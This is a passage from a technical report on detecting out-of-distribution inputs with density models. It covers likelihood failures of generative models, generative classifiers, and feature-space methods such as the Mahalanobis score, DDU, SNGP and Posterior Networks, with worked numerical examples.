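With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped almost perfectly, so no test based on average likelihood could have told them apart. The test also poorly suits the problem this report addresses, in which a classifier receives one strange input among ordinary ones. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely foreign.

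Researchers disagree about whether the density models are also wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that they probably are, and that a badly specified model can easily assign too high a density to a foreign input. In the two-Gaussian example with means −2 and +2, the true density is 0.054 at x = 0 and 0.20 at x = 2. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data has mean 0 and variance 5, which gives 0.18 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 2, so its density is highest in the sparse region between the classes. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures of plain likelihood alone do not prove that the models were miscalibrated, because its generalized typicality test worked well in the settings where plain likelihood had failed.

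A density model also has epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) observes that maximum likelihood picks one set of weights for generative models and classifiers alike, and questions why the density should be trusted on foreign inputs if the classifier is not. Averaging the five Glow models does not answer this question, because the average hides any disagreement among them. Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed a score that uses such disagreement and reported good results, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance.

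### Even a perfect density can fail

Even a generative model with no estimation error might fail to detect anomalies, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Changing the coordinates used to describe the data can change an object's density, but presumably not whether the object is anomalous.

If g is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the same object in the new coordinates is

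p_new(g(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂g/∂x|

An invertible change of coordinates g lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. For a single measurement x, let g be the cumulative distribution function, which maps x to the fraction of the data below it. Its derivative is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 for every input. In the two-Gaussian example, x = 20 had a density of about 10⁻⁷¹. In the new coordinates it lies less than 10⁻⁷² away from 1 and has density 1, like every other input. No information is lost, since g is invertible, but neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can now detect the outlier.

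Le Lan and Dinh's first proposition goes further. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density at x equal to s(x). Changing a single coordinate is enough:

g_D(x) = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The derivative of g_D with respect to x_D is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this derivative gives the density in the new coordinates, which is s(x). One could therefore choose s so that the true outliers get the highest density.

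Their second proposition covers methods that map data to a distribution fixed in advance, such as a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, for any two chosen points, a change of coordinates can swap their densities while preserving the overall distribution. So even if the features are Gaussian, the outliers may not be in the tails.

In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large. The two groups therefore have equal density, although most people would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. A density threshold instead flags a particular dark grey that is practically invisible among the black pixels.

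Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to deceive a detector. Their proofs show that density can fail in some coordinates, but not that pixels are among them. The evidence that it fails in pixels comes from the experiments with house numbers. Their proofs also assume that the training distribution has some density everywhere. Concurrent work that they cite assumes instead that the distributions of familiar and foreign images don't overlap, and attributes the house-number result to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the distributions overlap.

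They conclude only that using a density requires a justified choice of representation, not that densities are useless. The ratio of the data density to a background density does not depend on the coordinates, because the same volume factor appears in both densities and cancels. But someone has to choose the background density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

### Why classification suffers as well

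A generative classifier of images has to model p(x|y), and almost all the information in x is unrelated to y. At 3.5 bits per dimension, describing a 32 × 32 colour image takes about 10,750 bits, while a label with ten equally common values carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

On average, a perfect model that is given the label needs I(X; Y) fewer bits per image than one that is not. This mutual information cannot exceed the 3.3 bits in the label, which is about 0.001 bits per dimension when spread over 3,072 pixel values. For comparison, Glow's results on CIFAR-10 training and test images differed by 0.078 bits per dimension, or 240 bits per image. A model can therefore reach an excellent likelihood by learning textures and edges while learning very little about the classes.

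Bayes' rule compares log p(x|y) across ten classes, and each value is thousands of bits in size. Errors shared by every class cancel, but an error of a few bits in only some classes can change the prediction.

### Classifiers built on deep generative models

Several methods try to keep the density while giving the label more weight. JEM, the method of Grathwohl and colleagues that reads a joint density off a classifier's logits, does so by splitting the objective:

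log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the cross-entropy objective, so JEM still trains the class probabilities directly. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022), which applies the same construction to classifiers of human movement, writes out the normalising constant Z as an integral over all possible inputs. This integral can't be computed for images, but Z is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score lowest. After this training, there is good reason to expect the energy score to track log p(x). Grathwohl and colleagues report classification results that rival the state of the art of 2019, better calibration and OOD detection, and generated images close in quality to those from generative models of the time. But the density is still over pixels, so Le Lan and Dinh's objections apply in full.

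*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, 2020) addressed the imbalance by changing the objective to the information bottleneck. This objective rewards a representation for retaining information about the label and penalises it for retaining information about the input, with a weight that sets the balance. Because a flow is invertible and loses no information, Ardizzone introduced a small, controlled loss of information to make the objective usable while preserving the flow's ability to generate images.

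The weight matters because both extremes have drawbacks. Conventional generative classifiers gave better uncertainty estimates and OOD detection than discriminative ones but were considerably less accurate. At intermediate weights, Ardizzone found uncertainty estimates that compared well with those of both. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) tested generative classifiers beyond small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, on which most earlier claims for them rested. They judged the models by explainability and robustness and found them highly promising, though not a complete solution to either.

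Diffusion classifiers use today's image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε that someone has added to an image, and it can take a class y as a hint. The classifier adds noise to the input, asks the model to predict the noise once for each class, and picks the class whose hint gives the smallest error:

log p(x|y) ≈ −E_{ε,t} ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖² + constant

Here x_t is the image at noise level t and ε_θ is the model's prediction. The right-hand side is used in place of a bound on the log-likelihood and weights the noise levels differently, so it is not an exact density. Li and colleagues summarise earlier work in which diffusion models trained on ImageNet were competitive with discriminative classifiers. Other studies found that large pretrained generators rely more on shape and are more robust to artificial corruptions, but this may be because they had extra training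 data or were trained to remove noise.

### Better accuracy under shift

The strongest recent argument for generative classifiers is that they are less prone to shortcuts. CelebA contains very few blond men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can do well by partly recognising women. Once it classifies most training images correctly and confidently, its loss is close to zero, and further training does little to make it learn about hair. Li and colleagues argue that a generative classifier has to learn more than the shortcut because it has to model the whole image.

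They tested this on five standard benchmarks. They trained diffusion models for the four image datasets and a small language model, with a special starting token for each class, for the text dataset. The discriminative baselines included ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. They trained every classifier from scratch and did not use knowledge of the shift to tune it. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier did worst, on data from a new source, or on both at once.

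| Dataset | Ordinary training: usual / shifted | Best discriminative: shifted | Generative: usual / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds against misleading backgrounds) | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
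| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets, leading by 46 points on Waterbirds but by only half a point on CelebA. It was also more accurate on ordinary test data for three of them. On CivilComments, its ordinary accuracy was more than ten points lower, a loss many users would not accept.

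Li and colleagues then tested several explanations. On CivilComments, the gradient from majority-group examples soon vanished during discriminative training but stayed large during generative training, which fits the argument about shortcuts. Modelling the text as well as the label did not help. When they moved the class token from the start of the text to the end, so that the same network learned p(x) and p(y|x), its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% for p(y|x) alone and 61.4% for p(x|y). Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap. Replacing the pretrained image encoder with a simple one improved the result on Camelyon. On Waterbirds, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%, which was still far above the baselines.

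They reproduced the effect with GDA and logistic regression on artificial data that had one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. When the reliable feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 around its class mean, GDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until it had thousands. When the standard deviation rose to 0.6, logistic regression did better on both usual and shifted data. Generative classifiers seem to favour features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the features worth using are among them.

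All of these results concern accuracy. "Out-of-distribution" here describes new examples of the known classes, and the question is whether the classifier still labels them correctly. None of the experiments tests whether a low p(x) would have flagged the difficult examples or a foreign image. The two abilities can come apart completely, as a construction in the same paper makes clear. Take any generative classifier with equally common classes and mix each p(x|y) with a large share of some unrelated density r(x):

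p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) r(x)

The added term is the same for every class, so it changes neither the most likely class nor the accuracy. But as λ approaches zero, the input density approaches r(x), which can be any density.

The computation required is another obstacle. Training a diffusion model took a modest three days or so on one GPU, but classifying one image from a two-class dataset took 200 passes through the network, 100 for each class. Li and colleagues describe the amount of computation needed for inference as impractically high.

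### How far can the distribution change before the prediction does?

A joint model also lets us assess reliability through robustness quantification, which measures how wrong the model could be before its prediction would change. Unlike uncertainty quantification, this does not require estimating how wrong the model might actually be.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, replace the learned joint distribution P with a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some Q can change it. For discrete features the answer has a closed form. The worst Q puts all of its probability on the given input x together with the runner-up class. With Δ the difference between the joint probabilities of the two leading classes, the runner-up draws level when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so

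ε = Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ = P(x) · [P(ŷ|x) − P(y′|x)]

Here ŷ is the predicted class and y′ the runner-up. A prediction is fragile if their probabilities are close or if the input is rare. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, robustness is about 0.009 for an input with P(x) = 0.01 but below 0.000001 for one with P(x) = 0.000001, although the classifier is equally confident about both. Robustness can't be computed from a discriminative classifier alone because it doesn't model P(x).

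Detavernier and De Bock tested the measure on 14 small tabular datasets. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. The measure did poorly. With naive Bayes on a dataset of heart scans with 22 features, it scored 0.57, while the probability of the predicted class alone scored 0.95. A likely reason is that many rare combinations of features are still easy to classify, so multiplying by P(x) causes correct predictions to be rejected early.

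A second, local measure did much better. It perturbs the model's individual parameters instead of the whole joint distribution, which preserves the model's structure. It came first on six of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with generative forests, which are related to random forests but model the joint distribution. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the training feature values corrupted, it came first on nine datasets with naive Bayes. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) had found no clear winner between robustness and uncertainty, but a weighted average of the two rankings was usually the best or close to it. The 2026 paper suggests extending the local measure to image classifiers, which nobody has done yet.

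### From pixels to features

The failures on pixels all occur because the density of an image depends mostly on details such as smoothness and contrast, and little on the objects in it. A classifier's features leave out much of that detail.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same kind of flow on features. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the resulting vectors. The AUROCs were very different from those of the flow trained on raw images.

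| Training data | Foreign data | Density of pixels | Density of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| Faces | House numbers | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |

The feature vectors had 1,792 entries against 3,072 pixel values, so lower dimension alone can't account for the improvement. But EfficientNet had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the flow benefited from information that wasn't in its own training set. The 73.3% on house numbers is still weak for a far-OOD dataset. Pearce and colleagues reported that softmax confidence alone usually does better than that on image datasets.

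Modeling the density of features is also more practical, because a few Gaussians can replace a large generative model if they describe the features well enough. The softmax head still chooses the class, so classification doesn't depend on a likelihood in which thousands of bits of pixel detail can outweigh the label's contribution.

The proof by Le Lan and Dinh still applies in feature space. They state that the problem can persist in a learned representation with few dimensions, even one that contains only information relevant to the task. Moving to feature space replaces one choice of coordinates with another, and the new choice has to be justified by how the network was trained and how well density in feature space works in practice.

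## How is a density model fitted to the features of a trained classifier?

The simplest density model for features is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. Once the network is trained, fitting the Gaussians takes a single pass through the training data. Some other methods build a distance or a density into the network and use it to change the class probabilities.

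### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied GDA to the features of ordinary softmax classifiers without retraining them. Write z_i for the feature vector of training image i, N_c for the number of images in class c, and N for the total. The fit consists of a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

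μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i=c} z_i

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: y_i=c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

A new input with features z then gets the score

M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance measures deviations in units of the data's standard deviation in each direction. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 4, but adds 16 in a direction where it is 0.5.

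With D features, the log density of class c at z is −½d_c² − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π, where d_c is the Mahalanobis distance from z to μ_c. Because the classes share Σ, the last two terms are the same for every class and input. Ranking inputs by M(x) is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the nearest class.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might follow Gaussians, because GDA with a shared covariance gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer. Many other densities also lead to that form, so the argument shows only that the features could be Gaussian. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and matched the softmax layer's accuracy on three datasets. The means and covariance therefore describe the features well enough to separate the classes.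 But accuracy doesn't test how the density falls off far from the means, which matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The full method has two further steps. One perturbs the input before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ M(x))

One step moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score. This helps if familiar images gain more than unfamiliar ones, which Lee and colleagues observed but did not prove. The other step repeats the fit at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores. Early layers produce large grids of numbers, so the method first averages each channel over the image, which reduces 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid from 65,536 values to 64. Together, the two steps raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 93.9% to 99.1% in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

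The input perturbation and layer weights also make the method harder to use. Each perturbation requires computing a gradient and running the network again, so scoring an input takes more than one pass. Choosing ε and the layer weights also requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues chose them using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they then tested on. In practice, one seldom knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

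They therefore also tried tuning on adversarial versions of the familiar images. This lowered the AUROC on house numbers only from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network, but from 98.4% to 84.4% for the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100.

### DDU, step by step

Mukhoti and colleagues dropped the perturbation, the extra layers and the foreign tuning data. They suspected that Lee and colleagues had needed these steps because nothing in training had kept the features informative about unfamiliar inputs. DDU addresses this during training with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The rest of the method is GDA with a separate covariance matrix for each class:

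1. Train the network with the cross-entropy loss, applying spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training set through the network once. For each class, compute the mean μ_c, the covariance Σ_c = (1/(N_c − 1)) Σ_{i: y_i=c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ and the frequency π_c = N_c/N.
3. For a new input, compute the features z and the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N(z; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density.
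4. If q(z) is below a threshold, treat the input as out-of-distribution and do not trust the predicted class.
5. If q(z) is above the threshold, read the softmax entropy. Low entropy means a clear case, and high entropy an ambiguous one.

The order of the last two steps matters because softmax entropy measures ambiguity only for inputs like those the network was trained on. An engineer can recalibrate the softmax probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature without changing q(z), which doesn't depend on the logits.

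The threshold comes from the densities of the training examples, so setting it requires no out-of-distribution data. Mukhoti and colleagues flag points with density below the "99% quantile". This presumably means the value that 99% of training examples exceed, since the literal reading would flag nearly everything. The paper's Python sketch of DDU mistakenly flags inputs whose log density is above the threshold, but the formal algorithm in the same appendix correctly flags those below it.

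DDU sums the densities of all the classes, while Lee and colleagues use only the nearest class, but this difference has little effect. With K equally common classes, the sum is at most K times its largest term, so for ten classes it adds at most about 2.3 to the log density. DDU's separate covariance for each class can matter much more, because it makes the log density depend on how widely each class's features spread.

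### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and identity covariance matrices. The log-odds in favour of the second class are 4z₁ − 8, so the class probabilities depend only on z₁, while the density depends on both coordinates. At (2, 6), the squared distance to each mean is 2² + 6² = 40, so log q(z) = −log(2π) − 20 ≈ −21.8.

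| Features | Log density | Probability of the likelier class | Class entropy | DDU's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.5 | 0.9997 | 0.004 bits | Familiar and clear |
| (2, 0) | −3.8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (2, 6) | −21.8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | Unfamiliar |
| (8, 6) | −28.5 | practically 1 | practically 0 | Unfamiliar |

About 99% of examples drawn from these two classes have a log density above −7, so a threshold of −7 separates the first two points from the others. Entropy does not separate them, because it is the same at (2, 0) as at (2, 6) and lowest at (8, 6).

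DDU still needs the entropy to distinguish (2, 0) from a point such as (0, 1.6), which has about the same log density but clearly belongs to the first class.

Separate covariances let the model account for how spread out each class is. In the example, if the second class were three times as wide, with covariance 9I, the log density at (8, 6) would be −7.6 instead of −28.5, because a point 7.2 units from the mean is fairly ordinary for a class that wide. A shared covariance matrix would average the two spreads, overstating the spread of the narrow class and understating that of the wide one.

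### Why DDU keeps the softmax head

GDA provides its own class probabilities through Bayes' rule, so DDU could discard the softmax head and use a single model for everything. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because of what they call objective mismatch. The log of the joint density splits in the same way as JEM's objective:

log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z)

Fitting Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) maximises the average of log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z) over the training data. The best classifier would maximise the average of the first term, and the best density model would maximise the average of the second. At the GDA solution, the gradient of the total is zero, so the gradients of the two parts are equal and opposite. Unless both are zero, a small change to the Gaussians could improve either the classifier or the density model, but it would make the other worse.

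According to their Proposition 5.3, a classifier is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels, when it maximises the first term, and a density estimator is optimal when it maximises the second. A mixture with one component per class might not be able to maximise both terms, and if a Gaussian mixture does, it must be the GDA solution. This happens when the classes form perfectly separated clusters, which is unlikely with ambiguous data or wrong labels.

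Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated the conflict with three Gaussian classes in two dimensions, where 4% of the labels were wrong. They fitted Gaussians using each objective separately and measured the average loss.

| What the fit optimises | Loss on labels, −log q(y\|z) | Loss on density, −log q(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Labels and features jointly (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.76 |
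| Features only | not applicable | 4.71 |

Class probabilities can be uncertain only where the Gaussians of different classes overlap, and this overlap spreads density over places with little data. Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) fits the data more tightly and is overconfident near the class boundaries. But its density is almost as good as the best one, so the overconfidence is mostly a reason not to use GDA's class probabilities, and a much weaker reason to look for another density model.

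The same thing happened on real images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, GDA was almost as accurate as the softmax head (95.88% versus 95.97%) but less well calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.12%, compared with 2.23% for the softmax head. Temperature scaling reduced the softmax head's error to 0.85%.

The conflict also depends on limiting each class to one component. Mukhoti and colleagues note that a very narrow Gaussian around every training example would optimise both terms on the training set. But such a model would badly overfit, because it gives almost no density to anything between the examples.

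DDU is therefore a hybrid, and it lacks some advantages of a generative classifier. For example, the resistance to shortcuts that Li and colleagues found came from classifying with p(x|y), which DDU doesn't do.

### Distances and variances built into the network

DDU grew out of two methods that replace the softmax layer. In deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, each class has a centroid e_c, a point that its features should lie close to. The output for class c is

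K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where W_c is a matrix learned for that class, n is the length of e_c, and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty is the distance to its centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be close to zero.

Training uses a separate binary loss for each class, which pulls K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. Each centroid is a running average of its class's features and usually keeps at least 99% of its old value at each step. A penalty on the gradient of the outputs keeps the network sensitive to changes in the input.

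DUQ uses a distance similar to the one in GDA. If W_c is invertible, ‖W_c z − e_c‖² is a squared Mahalanobis distance with W_cᵀW_c in place of the inverse covariance. GDA estimates this matrix from the spread of the features, whereas DUQ learns it by minimising a classification loss. DUQ does not convert its distances into a normalised density, so it has no equivalent of q(z).

DUQ also gives only one score, so an input halfway between two centroids scores the same as an input equally far from one centroid but on the side away from the other, although only the first is ambiguous. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that DUQ captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but has no formal way to distinguish them, and *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, treats DUQ's score as total uncertainty.

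DUQ can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and carefully tuning the settings solved this, but DDU still trained more stably.

The other predecessor is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose variance grows with distance from the data. An exact one needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which is too large to invert. SNGP approximates it by turning z into m random features,

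φ_j(x) = √(2/m) cos(w_jᵀz + b_j)

where the w_j and b_j are random numbers that stay fixed. The dot product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is then close to exp(−½‖z − z′‖²), so it is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for very different ones. The logits are linear in φ, and only their weights need training.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) gives the remaining steps. In the last pass through the training data, SNGP adds up a precision matrix, shown here for two classes, and uses its inverse to compute a variance for each new input:

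P = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(x)

Here p_i is the predicted probability for training example i and τ is a positive constant. The variance is small when φ(x) resembles the random features of many training examples. The variance is similar to a squared Mahalanobis distance, but without subtracting a class mean. Each example is weighted by p_i(1 − p_i), so one predicted at 0.99 adds about a twenty-fifth as much as one predicted at 0.5.

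SNGP then divides every logit by √(1 + λv(x)), usually with λ = π/8, before applying the softmax. Suppose two classes have logits of 2.5 and −2.5. The first class gets a probability of 0.993 if the variance is zero and 0.84 if it is 20. The logits themselves also approach zero far from the data, so an unfamiliar input gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes.

The paper justifies this with a worst-case argument. If the true label probabilities could be anything outside the training domain, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. The paper acknowledges that if a network trained to recognize trucks is given an image of a pickup truck, predicting "truck" is more sensible than assigning equal probability to every class.

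SNGP can give nearly equal class probabilities to both an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one, so a user who sees only those probabilities can't tell which kind of input it is. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that sampling many sets of logits could separate the two in principle, but this would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP doesn't model. Gillis and Trappenberg note that SNGP also doesn't capture disagreement between different solutions that training could have reached. DDU doesn't either, since it also relies on the features of a single network.

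### Density as a count of evidence

Another group of methods predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one parameter α_c per class, which acts roughly like a count of observations of that class. The average probability of class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A larger α₀ means more certainty about the probabilities themselves.

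*Posterior Network* (2020) gets these parameters from feature density. It starts with the same prior count for every class, typically 1, and adds pseudo-observations equal to the class size times the class density:

α_c(x) = 1 + N_c q(z|c)

A separate normalising flow models the density of each class. According to the paper, the density must be properly normalised so that the evidence decreases with distance from the training data. The earlier two-dimensional example illustrates this effect if each class has 1,000 training examples and its true Gaussian as the density.

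| Features | α₁ | α₂ | Probability of the likelier class | Total α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 160.2 | 1.05 | 0.993 | 161 |
| (2, 0) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 45 |
| (2, 6) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (8, 6) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The prediction at (8, 6) is no longer confident, because the density there is so small that the prior counts outweigh it. The total α₀ still separates the ambiguous input at (2, 0) from the unfamiliar one at (2, 6). Posterior Network thus uses one Dirichlet distribution to provide the two kinds of information that DDU gets from separate models.

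The counts depend on the scale of the features, which is a weakness. Multiplying both coordinates by 10 divides every density by 100. The input at (0, 0) would then have 1.6 pseudo-observations instead of 159, and its class probability would fall from 0.993 to 0.72, although nothing else about the data has changed. DDU's ranking of inputs would stay the same. Posterior Network trains the features and the flows together, so training can adjust the scale, but the size of α₀ is meaningful only relative to that scale.

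Its successor, the Natural Posterior Network, uses a single density for all classes. It multiplies this by a fixed evidence budget to get a count n(x), while a separate output layer predicts the class probabilities p̂(y|x). The final prediction is a weighted average of the prior and this output:

p(y|x) = [n₀ p₀(y) + n(x) p̂(y|x)] / [n₀ + n(x)]

where n₀ is the weight of the prior p₀. The same rule works for other kinds of output, such as counts and real numbers, so the method also covers regression.

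*Density-Softmax* (2023) keeps the softmax but multiplies its logits by the feature density, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Low density shrinks the logits towards zero, which makes the probabilities more even. As with SNGP, the user gets a single set of probabilities and can't tell from it whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combined the two ideas in a method called DAEDL. It starts from evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output Dirichlet parameters directly, as 1 plus the evidence for each class. Such a network can be certain far from its training data, just as a softmax classifier can. DAEDL fits DDU's Gaussians to the features after training and rescales the log density,

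s(x) = (log q(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

where d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log densities in the training set, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 move to the nearer end. The Dirichlet parameters are then α_c = exp(s(x) a_c), with a_c the logit.

For example, logits of 3 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.95 when s = 1, 0.65 when s = 0.2 and 0.5 when s = 0. The average prediction is therefore a softmax with a temperature of 1/s, which rises as the input becomes less familiar. The bottom of the scale depends on a single training example, so a corrupted training image with an extremely low density would stretch the range and give most unfamiliar inputs a value of s near 1. *GEM-FI* (2026) builds on DAEDL by adding a gate that the network learns during training, so the reduction in confidence no longer depends only on a density fitted afterwards.

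### Covariance matrices from too few examples

GDA inverts a covariance matrix for each class. With D features, each matrix has D(D+1)/2 distinct entries. Wide-ResNet-28-10, the main network in the DDU experiments, has 640 features, so each class's matrix has 205,120. CIFAR-10 provides 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 provides only 500. Because 500 points can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, the estimated variance for a CIFAR-100 class is zero in at least 141 of the 640 directions. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the density is undefined.

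Variance estimates that are merely too small also give ordinary examples very low densities. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.000001. An ordinary new example that deviates from the mean by 0.1 in that direction then has 10,000 added to its squared Mahalanobis distance, which lowers its log density by 5,000.

In one of the DDU experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on parts of Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits. The average log density of the test images was about −2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the training data, or about 120 images per class, and −1,279 with 10%. The test digits can't have been unfamiliar enough to explain the first value, which more likely came from a nearly singular covariance matrix.

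The simplest remedy is to share one covariance matrix across classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) does this, citing the shortage of examples. On CIFAR-100, all 50,000 training images then help estimate the same 205,120 entries. The drawback is that the model assigns the same spread to narrow and wide classes.

Another option is to replace Σ_c with Σ_c + λI for some small λ, so that no variance falls below λ. As λ grows, the ranking approaches the one given by Euclidean distance, which Lee and colleagues found less effective than Mahalanobis distance. One can also average each class's own matrix with the shared one. SNGP already includes a similar term, τI, which guarantees that its precision matrix has an inverse. DDU's published algorithm includes no regularisation, but Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-100, so their implementation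 must have handled the problem somehow.

Even 5,000 examples per class are not enough for DDU's threshold to work as intended. Suppose that the 640 features of each class are exactly Gaussian and that all classes spread equally. The covariance matrix adapts to the examples used to estimate it, so their average squared Mahalanobis distance is almost exactly 640. For new examples from the same class, the expected value is

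640 × 4,999 / (5,000 − 640 − 2) ≈ 734

About 99% of training examples have a squared distance below roughly 720, but a threshold set there would reject more than half of new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. With a shared covariance matrix estimated from all 50,000 images, a threshold chosen the same way would reject about 2%, much closer to the intended 1%.

Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the true rates will differ. But the network has also fitted its features to the training images, which probably widens the gap between those images and new ones. AUROC does not reveal the problem because it compares foreign inputs with test images, and neither set was used to estimate the covariance. Setting the threshold on familiar examples held out from both the training and the density fit corrects the problem.

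## What must the features preserve for their density to be informative?

A density fitted to features can flag an unfamiliar input only if the network gives that input unusual features. Suppose each input is a pair of measurements (x₁, x₂). As in the earlier example, x₁ has class means of −2 and +2 and variance 1, while x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Only x₁ helps tell the classes apart, so a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy with the feature z = x₁ alone. The input (2, 20) then has the same feature as (2, 0) and the same feature density, 0.20, although its true density in input space is about 10⁸⁷ times lower.

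Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network so that distant inputs keep distinct features, as DUQ and SNGP also do.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

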